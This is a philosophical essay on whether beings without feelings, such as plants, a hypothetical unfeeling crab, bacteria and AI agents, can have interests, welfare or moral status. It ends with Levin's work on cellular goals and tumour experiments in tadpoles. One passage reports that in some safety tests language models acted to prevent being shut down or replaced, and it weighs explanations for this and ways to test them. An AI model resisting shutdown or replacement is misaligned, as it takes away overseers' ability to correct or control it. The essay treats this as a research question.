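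This can be read without contradiction. A building may have no interests because it has no conations at all, while a plant has none because it has only conations of the wrong sort. On this reading, the requirement of belief specifies which sort is essential.

Feinberg argues that desires involve belief, but he does not argue for the claim a biocentrist would deny, that interests can consist only of things that involve belief. If the "aims" in his first premise include unconscious goals and latent tendencies, as his list suggests, then his second premise is false, since an acorn's tendency to become an oak presupposes no belief. If they include only aims that involve belief, the second premise is true, but the first excludes plants from the start. Requiring belief makes his position consistent, but it gives no independent reason to think that plants lack interests.

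Feinberg's remarks about newborn babies cast further doubt on the claim that interests require belief. He suspects that in their first few hours babies lack even the rudimentary intellectual equipment that interests require, yet he says that their capacity to feel pain may be enough to give them an interest. A newborn in pain may have no belief about what the pain is or what would end it, so if pain is enough, belief is not necessary. Feinberg concludes that a patient in a vegetative state with incurable brain damage no longer has interests, except perhaps in the fulfilment of wishes she expressed earlier. Both may lack beliefs, but the baby can feel. Feinberg could say that interests require either belief or the capacity for pain, but he would then need to explain what the two have in common, and the natural answer is that both belong to conscious beings.

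### Singer on suffering

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be capable of suffering and enjoyment to have interests. A stone has no interest in not being kicked along a road, because nothing done to it can affect its welfare, but a mouse does, because it would suffer. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer dismissed talk of plants pursuing their own good as metaphor, and said that one might as well describe a river as striving to reach the sea. Bruckner rejects the view that welfare requires sentience, but calls it the default.

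Singer's comparison of the stone and the mouse supports his view less than it seems to, because the two differ in many ways besides the capacity to suffer. The stone also does not feed, grow or repair itself. A stone and a tree would make a better test, since neither can suffer but only the tree dies in a drought. Someone who thinks the drought is bad for the tree will not change her mind after hearing about the stone. The river is a closer comparison to the tree, because it moves steadily towards an end without feeling anything. But reaching water helps keep a tree alive, while reaching the sea does not help keep a river going.

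A common reply is that Singer confuses having an interest with taking an interest. A tree cannot care about rain, but that doesn't show that rain isn't good for it. Singer's argument does have this gap, although people's unnoticed interests, such as the one they have in their gut bacteria, are not counterexamples to it. He requires only that a being be able to suffer or enjoy something, not that it care about each thing in its interest. To conclude that nothing is good for a tree because it cannot care, he needs the further premise that nothing can be good or bad for a being to which nothing ever matters. His examples illustrate this premise for people who already accept it, but give others little reason to accept it.

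*What is sentience?* rejects the claim that only sentient beings can have interests, and distinguishes five kinds of interest. Tools and machines have functional interests, since oil, for example, helps a car serve its purpose. Plants also have biotic interests, which are the functional interests of living things. Conscious beings have conscious interests, thinking beings have sapient interests, and beings aware of themselves have self-conscious interests. As far as we know, anything with one kind of interest also has the earlier kinds, so a dog has biotic and functional interests as well as conscious ones. An artificial mind, if anyone ever built one, could be an exception, because it might be conscious without being alive.

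The article still concludes that only sentient beings have moral standing. Oil is objectively good for a car, but the car contains no subject that could care about it, and the same is true of water and a plant. The article acknowledges that this may look like assuming the conclusion, and answers that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere. It also challenges the view that we should consider a plant's interests but that other interests always outweigh them, because in practice this would be indistinguishable from ignoring them.

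So the disagreement with Singer is partly about words. Like Singer, the article says that plants lack a subject who could care, but it uses "interest" for what plants have and he does not. The article's usage is broad enough that a bacterium easily qualifies as having interests, but so does a car. This leaves open whether survival is good for the bacterium in some way that oil is not good for the car. The one difference the article mentions resembles Taylor's distinction between derivative and original goals, and it does not make the bacterium a subject to whom survival matters.

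### A good specimen and a good life

A retired violinist might be proud of how far she developed her talent and still wish she had practised less and enjoyed herself more. She was an excellent violinist, but her life was less rewarding for her than it could have been. The philosopher Wayne Sumner uses a similar case in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) to distinguish welfare, which is how well a life is going for the one who lives it, from what he calls perfectionist value. Something has perfectionist value if it is a good specimen of its kind, which can be true of a knife as well as a person.

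Dussault (2019), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, discusses how this distinction threatens biocentrism. Sumner thinks that a theory of welfare has to explain the words "for the one who lives it". A theory based on a being's attitudes can do this easily, because it judges the violinist's life by what she favours and dislikes. Attfield says instead that a living thing flourishes when it develops the capacities essential to its species. To Sumner, this sounds like a description of a good oak rather than an oak that is well off. Sumner allows that somebody might explain the words without mentioning attitudes, so he does not make his own view true by definition, but he thinks that nobody has yet done so.

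A biocentrist might answer that the standards for an oak are the oak's own, because they come from how it is organised and not from any user. Dussault replies that being intrinsic is not enough, because a rock's tendency to fall is intrinsic to the rock, but this does not make falling good for it.

Dussault thinks Sumner's criticism also applies to Varner's theory, which bases interests on the functions that natural selection gave an organism's parts. A defect that stops a worker bee from stinging, or keeps a salmon at sea, can save its life. If bees and salmon can suffer, an animal with such a defect seems better off because one of its parts has failed. Dussault infers that, in sentient animals, working parts usually promote welfare but do not constitute it. A deer's sharp hearing is good for the deer because it helps the deer avoid wolves, not simply because hearing is what ears are for.

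Varner could reply that survival is a biological interest too. The defective sting would then frustrate one of the bee's interests while protecting a more important one. Another of Dussault's examples is harder to answer in this way. A person who does not want children, and never will, gets a disease whose only effect is sterility. The disease saves them the trouble of contraception. Varner's theory implies that they have still lost something, but it is hard to see how they are worse off.

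Varner gives the example of a cat called Nanci, who badly wants to go outside, where she might have an accident or catch fleas. He thinks we need biological interests to explain why staying indoors can be good for her although she is unaware of the danger. But we can explain this without biological interests, because staying indoors can spare her the pain of an accident or the itching from fleas that she would feel later.

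It is less clear that these cases tell us anything about trees. The sterile person has wishes, and a lost function may not matter by the standard of those wishes. A tree has no wishes to provide another standard. One could therefore hold that functioning well is the whole of welfare in simple organisms, and that what welfare is changed once feelings and wishes evolved. Dussault objects that this requires two separate accounts of welfare. Its defender would also have to explain why normal functioning measures welfare in a tree but only perfection in a salmon. These are real difficulties, though someone already convinced that drought is bad for trees might accept them.

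Dussault himself gives up the claim that trees have welfare but still holds that they have a good of their own. He thinks "perfection" is a misleading word for what Sumner has in mind, because it suggests moral virtue, and proposes "health" instead. When we say water is good for an oak, we mean it promotes the oak's health, but when we say company is good for a dog, we usually mean it promotes the dog's welfare. A condition can impair health without reducing welfare, as sterility does for a person who is happy to be sterile.

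An idea of health that does not depend on welfare does seem useful. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Dussault (2021), in *Wakefield’s harmful dysfunction analysis of disorder and the problem of defining harm*, objects that if harm means a loss of well-being, the definition does not apply to plants, fungi or many invertebrates. It would then be counterintuitive that an elm with Dutch elm disease has no disorder.

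Dussault believes that having health is plausibly enough to make an oak a candidate for moral consideration, because some things are good or bad for its health. But accepting his proposal is a substantial concession for a biocentrist, because it means that a dying elm is unhealthy but not badly off in the way a sick dog is. On Dussault's account, things can go well or badly for the elm itself only if that means well or badly for its health.

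### Functional and final goods

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard connects welfare more closely to functioning. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), she says that something is functionally good for a thing if it helps the thing perform its function well, as sharpening does for a knife. Following Aristotle, she takes an organism's function to be its own survival and reproduction, so water is functionally good for an oak. A final good is an end of action, something an agent could see as worth pursuing. Korsgaard thinks final goods came into the world with animals. An oak merely takes up water, but a thirsty dog makes finding water the end of its actions, and it stays alive partly by having such ends.

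Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, describes how awareness might have evolved. Plants respond to dryness by growing deeper roots, and single cells recoil from some things that would harm them. About 600 million years ago, some living things began to perceive their surroundings. Perception alone would not have helped them, since an animal that noticed a predator but was indifferent to it would not flee. Awareness had to come with attraction and aversion, and so with hunger, pain and fear. From then on there were beings that experienced their own condition as good or bad for themselves. Korsgaard concedes that there may be no sharp line between perception and the way a plant turns its leaves to the sun.

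She agrees with Singer that all sentient beings have moral standing, but she thinks an animal's good is to function well, rather than to feel pleasure. Pleasure guides a healthy animal towards what is good for it, and feeling pleasure on the right occasions is also part of functioning well. On this view, an animal has a final good because it is conscious, and its way of functioning determines what that good is.

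Korsgaard also objects to how Singer understands the word "for". Singer once imagined his daughter Naomi protesting that their dog, Max, would lose everything if he died. He answered that they could have another dog bred, which would have good experiences in Max's place. Korsgaard thinks this treats Max as a location where good experiences happen rather than as someone for whom they are good. She holds that all goods are "tethered" to the beings they are good for, so Max's death is bad for Max, and another dog's pleasures do not make up for that.

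Korsgaard's account leaves it unclear whether an oak has a function of its own. Some people find it unscientific to say that organisms have a function, and she answers that the function exists from the organisms' own point of view, which arose as conscious selves evolved. But an oak has no conscious self. Either it has no function, in which case nothing is functionally good for it, or we give it one from our point of view as agents. If we do, the oak's functional good is less independent of us than it seemed.

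Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues that a good hammer is one that makes a person good at hammering. It must be heavy enough to drive the nail but light enough for the person to control, and it would be no good for a fish. The hammer's goodness therefore depends on its being good for someone. She says that cleaning the filter is "good for" an air conditioner only in an analogous way. An oak has no user, and by "someone" Korsgaard means, at least primarily, a human being or an animal. She also writes that the good came into existence with life, which suggests that plants have some place in its history. But if everything good must be good for someone, and an oak is not someone, it is hard to see how water could be good for an oak in any fuller sense than cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner.

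### Feeling and the pursuit of one's own good

Animals differ from oaks in two ways on Korsgaard's account. They feel, and they represent and pursue things that help them to function. In a thirsty dog the two go together, so it is not obvious which of them gives the dog a final good. One way to find out is to imagine cases in which they come apart:

| Case | Does it feel? | Does it represent and pursue what keeps it functioning? |
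|---|---|---|
| A thirsty dog looking for water | Yes | Yes |
| A creature in pain that cannot act | Yes | No |
| An unfeeling crab that plans its route | No | Yes |
| An oak | No | No |

An animal can pursue its own good without thinking that anything is good for it. A dog wants water but presumably has no idea that water keeps its kidneys working. If final goods required such a thought, few animals other than humans would have any. It must be enough for the dog to represent and want something that in fact helps it function.

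Suppose a creature feels severe pain but has no aims and can do nothing about the pain. Its pain still seems bad for it. Korsgaard might say that such a creature is a damaged member of a kind that does pursue ends, as she says that an infant is a rational being at an early stage of life and not a different kind of being. That would cover a paralysed dog, but not a species of animals that were fixed to the seabed, felt pain and had never been able to respond to it. Evolution would be unlikely to produce such a species, because pain that guides no behaviour is useless. But if one existed, few people would deny that pain was bad for these animals just because they did not act. Feeling therefore seems to be enough for some things to be bad for a being, even if it pursues no ends.

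The crab example tests whether interests also require feeling. Suppose the crab experiences nothing, though real crabs may well have feelings. It still tracks its energy reserves and the damage to its shell, predicts how each route across the rocks would affect both, and takes the one that will leave it in the best condition. It represents more about its own condition than the dog does, and unlike an oak, it can be mistaken about what will help it.

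Korsgaard says that only beings with conscious selves have a final good, which excludes the crab, but her reasons do not clearly exclude it. She argues that perception would have been useless without "something like motivational states", and then describes these states as experiences of attraction and aversion. The evolutionary argument supports the need for motivation but not for experience. A signal that turned the crab back from a dangerous route would be just as useful whether or not the crab felt afraid. If having a final good only requires a being to function partly by making what is functionally good for it the end of its actions, the crab has one.

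Korsgaard could appeal instead to the crab's lack of a point of view. The crab has one in the sense that its map of the shore is organised around its position and what might happen to its shell. But for Korsgaard, a being with a point of view experiences its condition as good or bad, and the crab does not. If she makes this appeal, though, experience makes the difference, and the ability to represent and pursue one's own good explains much less than it first appeared to.

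This is probably the better reading of her view, since it also explains the case of the creature that cannot act. Its drawback is that it gives the planning crab, like the oak, a functional good at most, even though only the crab represents ends and tries to achieve them. Some people will find this acceptable, because no one is there to mind if the crab breaks its shell. Others will think that a being with its own aims loses something just by failing to achieve them. To defend this, they would need to explain how achieving its aims could be good for a being that will never feel better for it.

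## Desire and autonomy without feeling

One possible explanation is that getting what you want is good for you even if you feel nothing when you get it. If the planning crab wants an intact shell, breaking the shell is bad for the crab even though it doesn't hurt. It is unclear, however, whether an animal that feels nothing can want anything. Real hermit crabs seem to weigh the quality of their shells against the strength of an electric shock, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this kind of weighing makes it more likely that an animal has feelings. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) replies that weighing may also happen without consciousness, as when a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board. Whether such a program wants to keep its bishop depends on what counts as wanting.

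### The man who turns on radios

Philosophers use "desire" in a thin sense and in an affective sense. The thin sense does not mention feelings. It defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For example, a woman who wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at nine is disposed to get to the station before nine.

Mogensen (2024) writes in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that the thin sense of desire is arguably the standard one in analytic philosophy, but it implies that nobody can voluntarily do something they don't want to do. People often say they have done so. US president George H. W. Bush said he did not want to agree to some of his opponents' demands, but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. He lacked a desire in the affective sense, which requires that the prospect appeal to the person. Mogensen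 takes this to involve a positive affective state, or at least a disposition to have one. Affective states include emotions, moods, pains and itches.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who has only a thin desire. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this is not a reflex, since the man would enter a room if he believed there were radios inside, but not if he believed they were wired with explosives.

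Quinn thought this disposition might explain why the man turns on a radio, but did not give him any reason to do it. Smithies and Weiss defend this verdict by imagining the man thinking it over. He doesn't enjoy turning on radios, it does nobody any good, and his habit of doing it doesn't count in its favour. They hold that people have a reason to act only if it would be rational for them to believe, on reflection, that they have one. They conclude that he has no reason to turn on radios and also no desire to, because a real desire would give him a reason. Quinn thought the man lacks the thought that turning on radios leads to something good, while Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a disposition to feel attracted to turning them on.

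The man also does not seem to become better off each time a radio comes on, which suggests that satisfying a thin desire does not by itself benefit anyone. But the example may be misleading, because his disposition is unconnected to the rest of his life. The crab protects its shell as part of how it stays alive, and someone might think this makes satisfying its desire good for it.

A self-preserving system has a thin desire to survive only if it also has something like beliefs. The crab qualifies, because its route depends on its map of the shore. The bacterium is a borderline case, since only a generous theory would count its short chemical memory as a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a higher standard set by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, by which a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it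 as a physical system or an artefact does. The chemistry of receptors and motors explains the bacterium's swimming well, so the bacterium probably has no desires by Dennett's standard. Self-preservation gives neither the crab nor the bacterium an affective desire to survive, because a system can feed, repair itself and avoid damage without anything appealing to it.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a similar question. In some safety tests, models have acted to prevent people from shutting them down or replacing them. A model may do this because it is trying to finish a task and cannot do so once it is off. Training may have rewarded it for getting past obstacles, which it may take to include a shutdown. It may be imitating the many stories in its training text in which people and machines fight to survive, or responding to hints in an artificial scenario about what the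 testers expect. It may also have acquired a lasting aim of staying in operation. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing the circumstances, as psychologists do with rats. For example, if a model stops resisting once another system has agreed to finish its task, it was probably resisting in order to get the task done. But even a lasting aim of staying in operation would be a desire only in the thin sense, unless there were other reason to think that continuing appealed to the model.

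### Wellbeing from satisfied desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a system could have wellbeing without experiences. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with stored text that records what the agent has observed, what it plans and what it wants. In 2023 Park and colleagues described language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

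It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. The goal was also a sentence in the agent's files, and its presence there helped to cause what the agent did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent had desires on most theories of desire, including those that require an inner representation of the thing desired. They think it is an open question whether language agents are conscious, but they argue that wellbeing does not depend on the answer:

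1. An agent without experiences can have desires.
2. It is good for an agent to get what it desires.
3. Anything that can have goods of this kind is a welfare subject.
4. So an agent without experiences can be a welfare subject.

People who deny that getting what one desires is good may instead accept an objective-list theory, on which things like knowledge, reasoning and achievement are good for whoever has them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of Voyager, a program that plays the computer game Minecraft. When Voyager makes a new item, it saves the instructions and can then use them as a single step in making something more difficult. On a perfectionist theory, a thing's wellbeing consists in developing the capacities of its kind, so Voyager might gain a good deal of wellbeing as its skills accumulate.

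Sumner's distinction between a good specimen and a good life is a problem for this suggestion. Voyager clearly becomes a better Minecraft player, but it may not be any better off. Some perfectionists would also refuse to apply their theory to a program. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) notes that Thomas Hurka and Richard Kraut connect the relevant capacities with being alive. On a view like Kraut's, a bacterium has a better claim to be doing well than Voyager does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would reject the bacterium's claim because they think wellbeing depends partly on having a mental life. They allow that growing is in some sense good for a plant, but deny that this gives the plant wellbeing. Their argument therefore supports attributing interests to the planning crab much more than to the bacterium.

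### Whether consciousness is an extra condition

A critic could accept that unfeeling agents satisfy their desires and still insist that only conscious beings benefit from doing so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond by imagining a being with a human body that behaves just like a human but has no experiences. They then imagine it acquiring one experience, an unchanging field of white. If achieving its aims did not benefit it before, it is hard to see why the white field would change that. They think a constant mild pleasure, unrelated to anything the being does, would make no difference either.

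This is a good objection to the idea that consciousness is an entry condition, unconnected with the goods it gives access to. It has less force against the view that experience must be part of the good itself, so that a friendship, for example, benefits people only if they can enjoy it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that anything consciousness adds must be connected with particular goods. Their case against requiring experience in every good rests largely on the theories most philosophers of wellbeing accept, and on examples of people whose lives seem to go badly although their experiences are pleasant. A person who spent her life in a machine that gave her any experience she chose might feel wonderful and still miss much of what she wanted.

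Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also describe someone whose desires come true while she is asleep and unconscious. When she wakes up, she might naturally say that her life improved during the night. One could reply that she benefits because she still has the capacity for consciousness while she sleeps. They object that a being might have this capacity and never use it, and it would be odd if merely having it were enough to benefit. But the sleeper has used hers. She cared about these things before she fell asleep, much as Feinberg cares about his reputation, and the crab has never cared about anything in that way.

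Other philosophers reject their conclusion. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, maintains that sentience should still be required for welfare. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories do not imply that current AI systems have wellbeing.

### Goods that leave a being cold

The premise that it is good for an agent to get what it desires is doubtful if "desire" has only its thin sense. Suppose a woman would love the last slice of pizza but leaves it out of politeness. She does what she is most disposed to do, so a thin theory implies that she is better off. Yet it seems more natural to say that she sacrificed her own interests a little for good manners. Mogensen thinks the affective sense of "desire" explains this, because the pizza appeals to her and following etiquette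 does not. He also notes that many philosophers attribute beliefs and desires to corporations, but that we do not feel sympathy for a company like Samsung.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the suggestion that only genuine attraction counts, and propose that an unfeeling agent might have it too. On their proposal, an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, not through compulsion or rote habit. This excludes the man with the radios. But the woman may also reason her way to leaving the pizza, because being polite is one of her goals. She would then count as genuinely attracted to leaving it, so the proposal doesn't explain why she seems to have given something up.

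In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that only a being capable of affective states can gain or lose welfare. He notes that many theories of welfare already imply this. Hedonism requires pleasure, and even objective-list theories often list mostly goods that involve emotion, such as loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty. He also appeals to the popular idea that what is good for people must resonate with them and not leave them cold. Everything leaves a being without affective states cold, so nothing could be good for it.

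Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that having desires is enough for something to resonate. Dale Dorsey also denies that valuing something requires affect. Mogensen disagrees and gives the example of Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes that he would be best off living in a small town near his family. Stan's beliefs are coherent, and he knows what life there is like, but whenever he visits, he is glum and struggles to get out of bed. Mogensen judges that Stan is wrong about what is good for him.

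That seems right about Stan, but he has feelings, and they count against the town. The example suggests a person's feelings can override his judgement when the two conflict. A being that has never had feelings has none to conflict with its judgement, so its case could be different. Mogensen's argument is stronger if one already thinks a good must move the being it benefits.

Even if welfare requires affect, it might not require consciousness. Mogensen's earlier paper describes experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how participants said they felt, but they affected how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Berridge and Winkielman concluded that the faces had caused affective reactions that people could not detect in themselves. Critics suggest that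 the participants felt something too faint or brief to report.

Mogensen also cites experiments in which researchers repeatedly simulated a predator approaching flies from overhead. The flies moved and hopped more, and took tens of seconds to calm down afterwards. The number of passes also influenced whether hungry flies stayed at a patch of food. This looks something like fear, whether or not the flies are conscious. If unconscious fear is possible, the planning crab might have it too, and a threat to its shell could then be bad for it on Mogensen's account. A bacterium is a much weaker candidate. It registers some of its own condition, for example when channels in its membrane respond to stretching, but a system can do that without any concern for its condition, as a car with a fuel gauge does.

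### What specialists thought in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Fifty of them estimated how likely it was that a computer system could have a capacity for welfare but no capacity for subjective experience. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points and an interquartile range of 28.4 points. The mean was nearly twice the median because a minority gave much higher estimates.

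These figures are weak evidence about who is right. Caviola and Saad report that many participants had not thought much about the question or struggled to understand it, and at least one took a computer's welfare to mean its ability to help humans. Participants who thought welfare requires experience said very little about the arguments that desires or knowledge might be enough for it. The survey also asked only about benefits and harms that are morally significant in themselves, for systems with about as much capacity for welfare as a human. Someone who shared Basl's view that machines have interests but that these don't matter morally would therefore have had to give a low figure.

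### Vulcans and robots

A being might matter morally even if nothing is good or bad for it. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. If only sentient beings had moral status, it would be permissible to kill any number of Vulcans to give a sentient creature some small benefit, which in Mogensen's version is a huckleberry for a hamster. Chalmers thinks that killing Vulcans for such a small benefit would be monstrous, and Mogensen is inclined to agree.

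If they are right, a being can have moral status without being able to feel good or bad. It does not follow that Vulcans have welfare, since killing them might be wrong for some other reason. We also cannot learn from the example whether beings with no experiences matter, because Vulcans see, hear and think consciously. Chalmers holds that consciousness is what gives a being moral status. According to Mogensen, Chalmers seems to find it at least reasonable to think that it would be acceptable to kill zombies, which are physically just like humans but have no experiences, for trivial benefits.

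The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a distant planet of robots that make art, form friendships and raise families, although, according to our best science, they experience nothing. A scientist catches a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to let it go. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong for the scientist to continue, and that the robots matter because they have preferences about their own lives and act on them.

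Mogensen shares Kagan's verdict but doubts this explanation, because corporations also seem to have such preferences and breaking one up does not seem wrong in the same way. He thinks we respond to the robots' apparent emotions. He also warns against relying heavily on the case. It is hard to picture a desperate mother while remembering that she feels nothing, so readers may be reacting to a conscious mother they have imagined by mistake. The planning crab does not plead with anyone, so it is less likely to mislead us this way, but there is much less agreement that breaking its shell would wrong it.

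### Autonomy without welfare

In a later paper, Mogensen suggests a different reason why Vulcans matter. He doubts that consciousness alone explains it, and imagines an animal fixed to the seabed whose whole mental life is a low, muffled, unchanging tone. This animal does not seem to matter much more than an unconscious organism beside it. He argues that Vulcans matter because they also have autonomy, the capacity to govern their own lives by reason.

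Mogensen describes an autonomous agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. Artemis can act on rational reflection and is not simply led by impulses. Her judgements about what is good or what she ought to do are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she responds to them appropriately. She is good at working out her options and their consequences. Her values do not come from manipulation that bypassed her control over her own mind. He claims that these conditions are together enough for autonomy, but not that every autonomous agent must meet all of them.

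None of the conditions involves affect. Suppose Artemis turns on a radio because she judges that her neighbours ought to hear a flood warning. Unlike Quinn's man, she sees something worthwhile in what she is doing, so her action makes sense even if she feels no concern for them. Mogensen therefore thinks that a being could be autonomous without being a welfare subject.

Mogensen argues that we could still wrong such a being, because some of what we owe to other people does not depend on their welfare. It would be wrong to slip tiny amounts of meat into a vegan housemate's stew to improve her health, even if she would never notice and would be better off. This holds whether she avoids meat for her own sake or for the sake of animals. He also points out that killing a happy person against her will does not seem much worse than killing an unhappy one, although the happy person loses more. If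 respect for people's autonomy explains these judgements, it could apply equally to Artemis.

A critic might say that respect for autonomy matters only in beings who can also benefit or suffer. The housemate can do both, so her case does not rule this out. To answer the critic, Mogensen relies on the Vulcans, who in his view have autonomy but no welfare. People who do not find it wrong to kill Vulcans have less reason to accept his conclusion.

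Self-preservation alone falls well short of Mogensen's conditions. A bacterium makes no judgements about what it should do. The planning crab can compare routes across the rocks and correct its mistakes about them, but it cannot ask whether an intact shell is worth the trouble. The dying woman from the discussion of Spinoza can ask whether a longer life is worth having, and she decides that it is not. She shows more autonomy in giving up her survival than the crab does in protecting its own. The crab lacks something close to reflective knowledge, the last of the grades of awareness described earlier. Because the conditions are only meant to be sufficient, failing them does not prove that the crab has no autonomy. But anyone who claims that it has some would need evidence beyond the fact that it keeps itself in good repair.

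It is also uncertain whether a being without experiences could be autonomous. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can often guess correctly whether an object is in a part of their visual field where they consciously see nothing. Even so, they do not seem justified in believing that the object is there. If perception justifies beliefs only when it is conscious, an agent without experiences could not rationally form beliefs about its surroundings, and so could not be autonomous in the way Artemis is. Mogensen finds this argument persuasive but leaves the question open.

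Moral status of this kind would also be more limited than the status of a being with welfare. Others may have a duty to give someone money she needs for food, but not money she wants for her church, even if she cares more about the church than about eating. Mogensen infers that duties to help depend largely on welfare. An autonomous being without welfare could therefore demand that others leave it alone, but it would have a much weaker claim to their help.

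### Persons who feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, also try to ground moral status in reason, but they start from John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls held that people count as full and equal members of society because they have two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and acting from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with no experiences could in principle have both. They do not think current AI systems have these powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless people deliberately design the systems to do so.

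The sense of justice seems to require the right motive as well as the right behaviour. Rawls distinguished citizens who are committed to fair principles from those who follow them only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this distinction depends on reliability, not feeling. A committed citizen would still follow the principles even if breaking them became advantageous. Researchers could test an artificial system for this reliability by checking whether it makes the same choices in a majority as in a minority.

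A conception of the good need not mention feelings either. An artist may devote her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an unfeeling system could similarly aim to learn as much as possible or to help people in need. They argue that even though such a system would feel nothing when it succeeded, it would be paternalistic to tell a capable agent that the things it values cannot be good for it.

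This reply supports the system's right to choose its aims more strongly than it supports the claim that achieving them benefits the system. Stan has every right to move to his small town, and stopping him would be paternalistic, but he may still be miserable there. The artist is also not a clear example of welfare without feeling. She may not care about her happiness, but she can be happy or miserable, and her life might go worse for her if the work made her wretched.

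Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue that a political definition of a person should not depend on a theory of welfare, because reasonable citizens disagree about such theories. That disagreement may be a good reason for a state not to require sentience for citizenship, but it does not settle which theory of welfare is true. A being that lacks the two moral powers may also still have interests. Rawls thought that animals have no conception of the good, but that people still owe them compassion because of their interests. A bacterium has neither power, so it is not a person in Rawls's sense, but it could still have interests if interests do not require a mind.

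## Collective goals that no one is aware of

A liver cell takes in food and repairs itself, much as a bacterium does. It also makes proteins for a person's blood, without knowing anything about that person. An ant colony raises the opposite problem, because the colony as a whole chooses nests and regulates its foraging, although none of its ants seems to know what the colony is doing.

### The boundary of a self

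In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin defines a self by the goals it can pursue. The self's boundary encloses all the events it can measure and try to affect, however far away in space or time. Levin calls this a cognitive "light cone", after the term in physics for the events a signal can reach. A tick's light cone is tiny because the tick senses and acts only on what is right next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen several miles away in two weeks. A person can work for decades towards something on another continent. Levin uses "goal" in the engineer's sense, and apart from a few remarks he makes no claims about consciousness.

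Cells that work together can have much larger goals, in this sense, than any of them could have alone. When experimenters disturb a tadpole's development so that its eyes and jaws are in the wrong places, these organs move along unusual paths and stop once they form a largely normal frog face. The tubes in a developing kidney are normally about ten cells around, but if experimenters make the cells much bigger, a single cell may bend around on itself to form a tube of the same width. These are good examples of plasticity in Nagel's sense. The end state also belongs to the group of cells, because a face is an arrangement of many cells.

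Levin explains cancer as a shrinking of this boundary. Cells in healthy tissue exchange electrical and chemical signals, partly through gap junctions, channels that connect neighbouring cells. If a cell stops receiving these signals, it falls back on the goals of its single-celled ancestors. It multiplies as much as it can, moves to wherever conditions are best, and treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Its goals also cover a shorter time. Healthy cells help to maintain organs for decades, often much longer than they live, whereas a tumour may kill the body and itself within a year. Levin considers healthy cells and cancer cells "equally selfish", but holds that healthy cells work for a bigger self.

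### Voltage and tumours in tadpoles

Levin's laboratory has tested part of this account in frogs. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, and a tumour cell is usually less negative inside than its healthy neighbours. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether the voltage of distant cells also affects tumours. In 16-cell frog embryos, they injected one cell with RNA for an oncogene, a gene that can cause cancer. The oncogenes they used produce tumour-like growths in up to half of the embryos. They injected a distant cell with RNA for a potassium channel that makes cells more negative inside.

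Fewer of these embryos developed growths than embryos that had received only the oncogene. The reduction was more than a third for one oncogene (225 embryos) and 29.4% for another (292 embryos). If 40 out of 100 embryos would otherwise have had growths, a 30% reduction would leave 28. The effect is substantial but far from a cure. Many embryos had no visible growth even though the injected cells were still making plenty of the oncogene's protein.

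Potassium itself was not responsible. Raising embryos in a chloride-rich solution, which changes the voltage in the same direction, reduced growths from a third oncogene by 37.5%. When Chernet and Levin gave cells without the oncogene a defective version of one chloride channel, the solution no longer had this effect.

Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, controlled the voltage with light. They injected the oncogene into the same cell as one of two light-sensitive proteins that make cells more negative inside, then exposed the embryos to light for 24 hours. Growths appeared in 32% fewer embryos with one protein and 31% fewer with the other. In another experiment, they switched on the light only after growths had formed. The growths returned to normal tissue in 31% more of the lit tadpoles than of the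 unlit ones (p = 0.003), so the voltage still affected growths after they had formed.

A change in voltage can also have the opposite effect. Chernet and Levin describe earlier work in which making the voltage of one group of cells less negative caused pigment cells elsewhere in the tadpole to multiply and invade other tissues, without any damage to their DNA. According to Levin, chance determines which tadpoles are affected, but all the pigment cells in an affected tadpole convert together.

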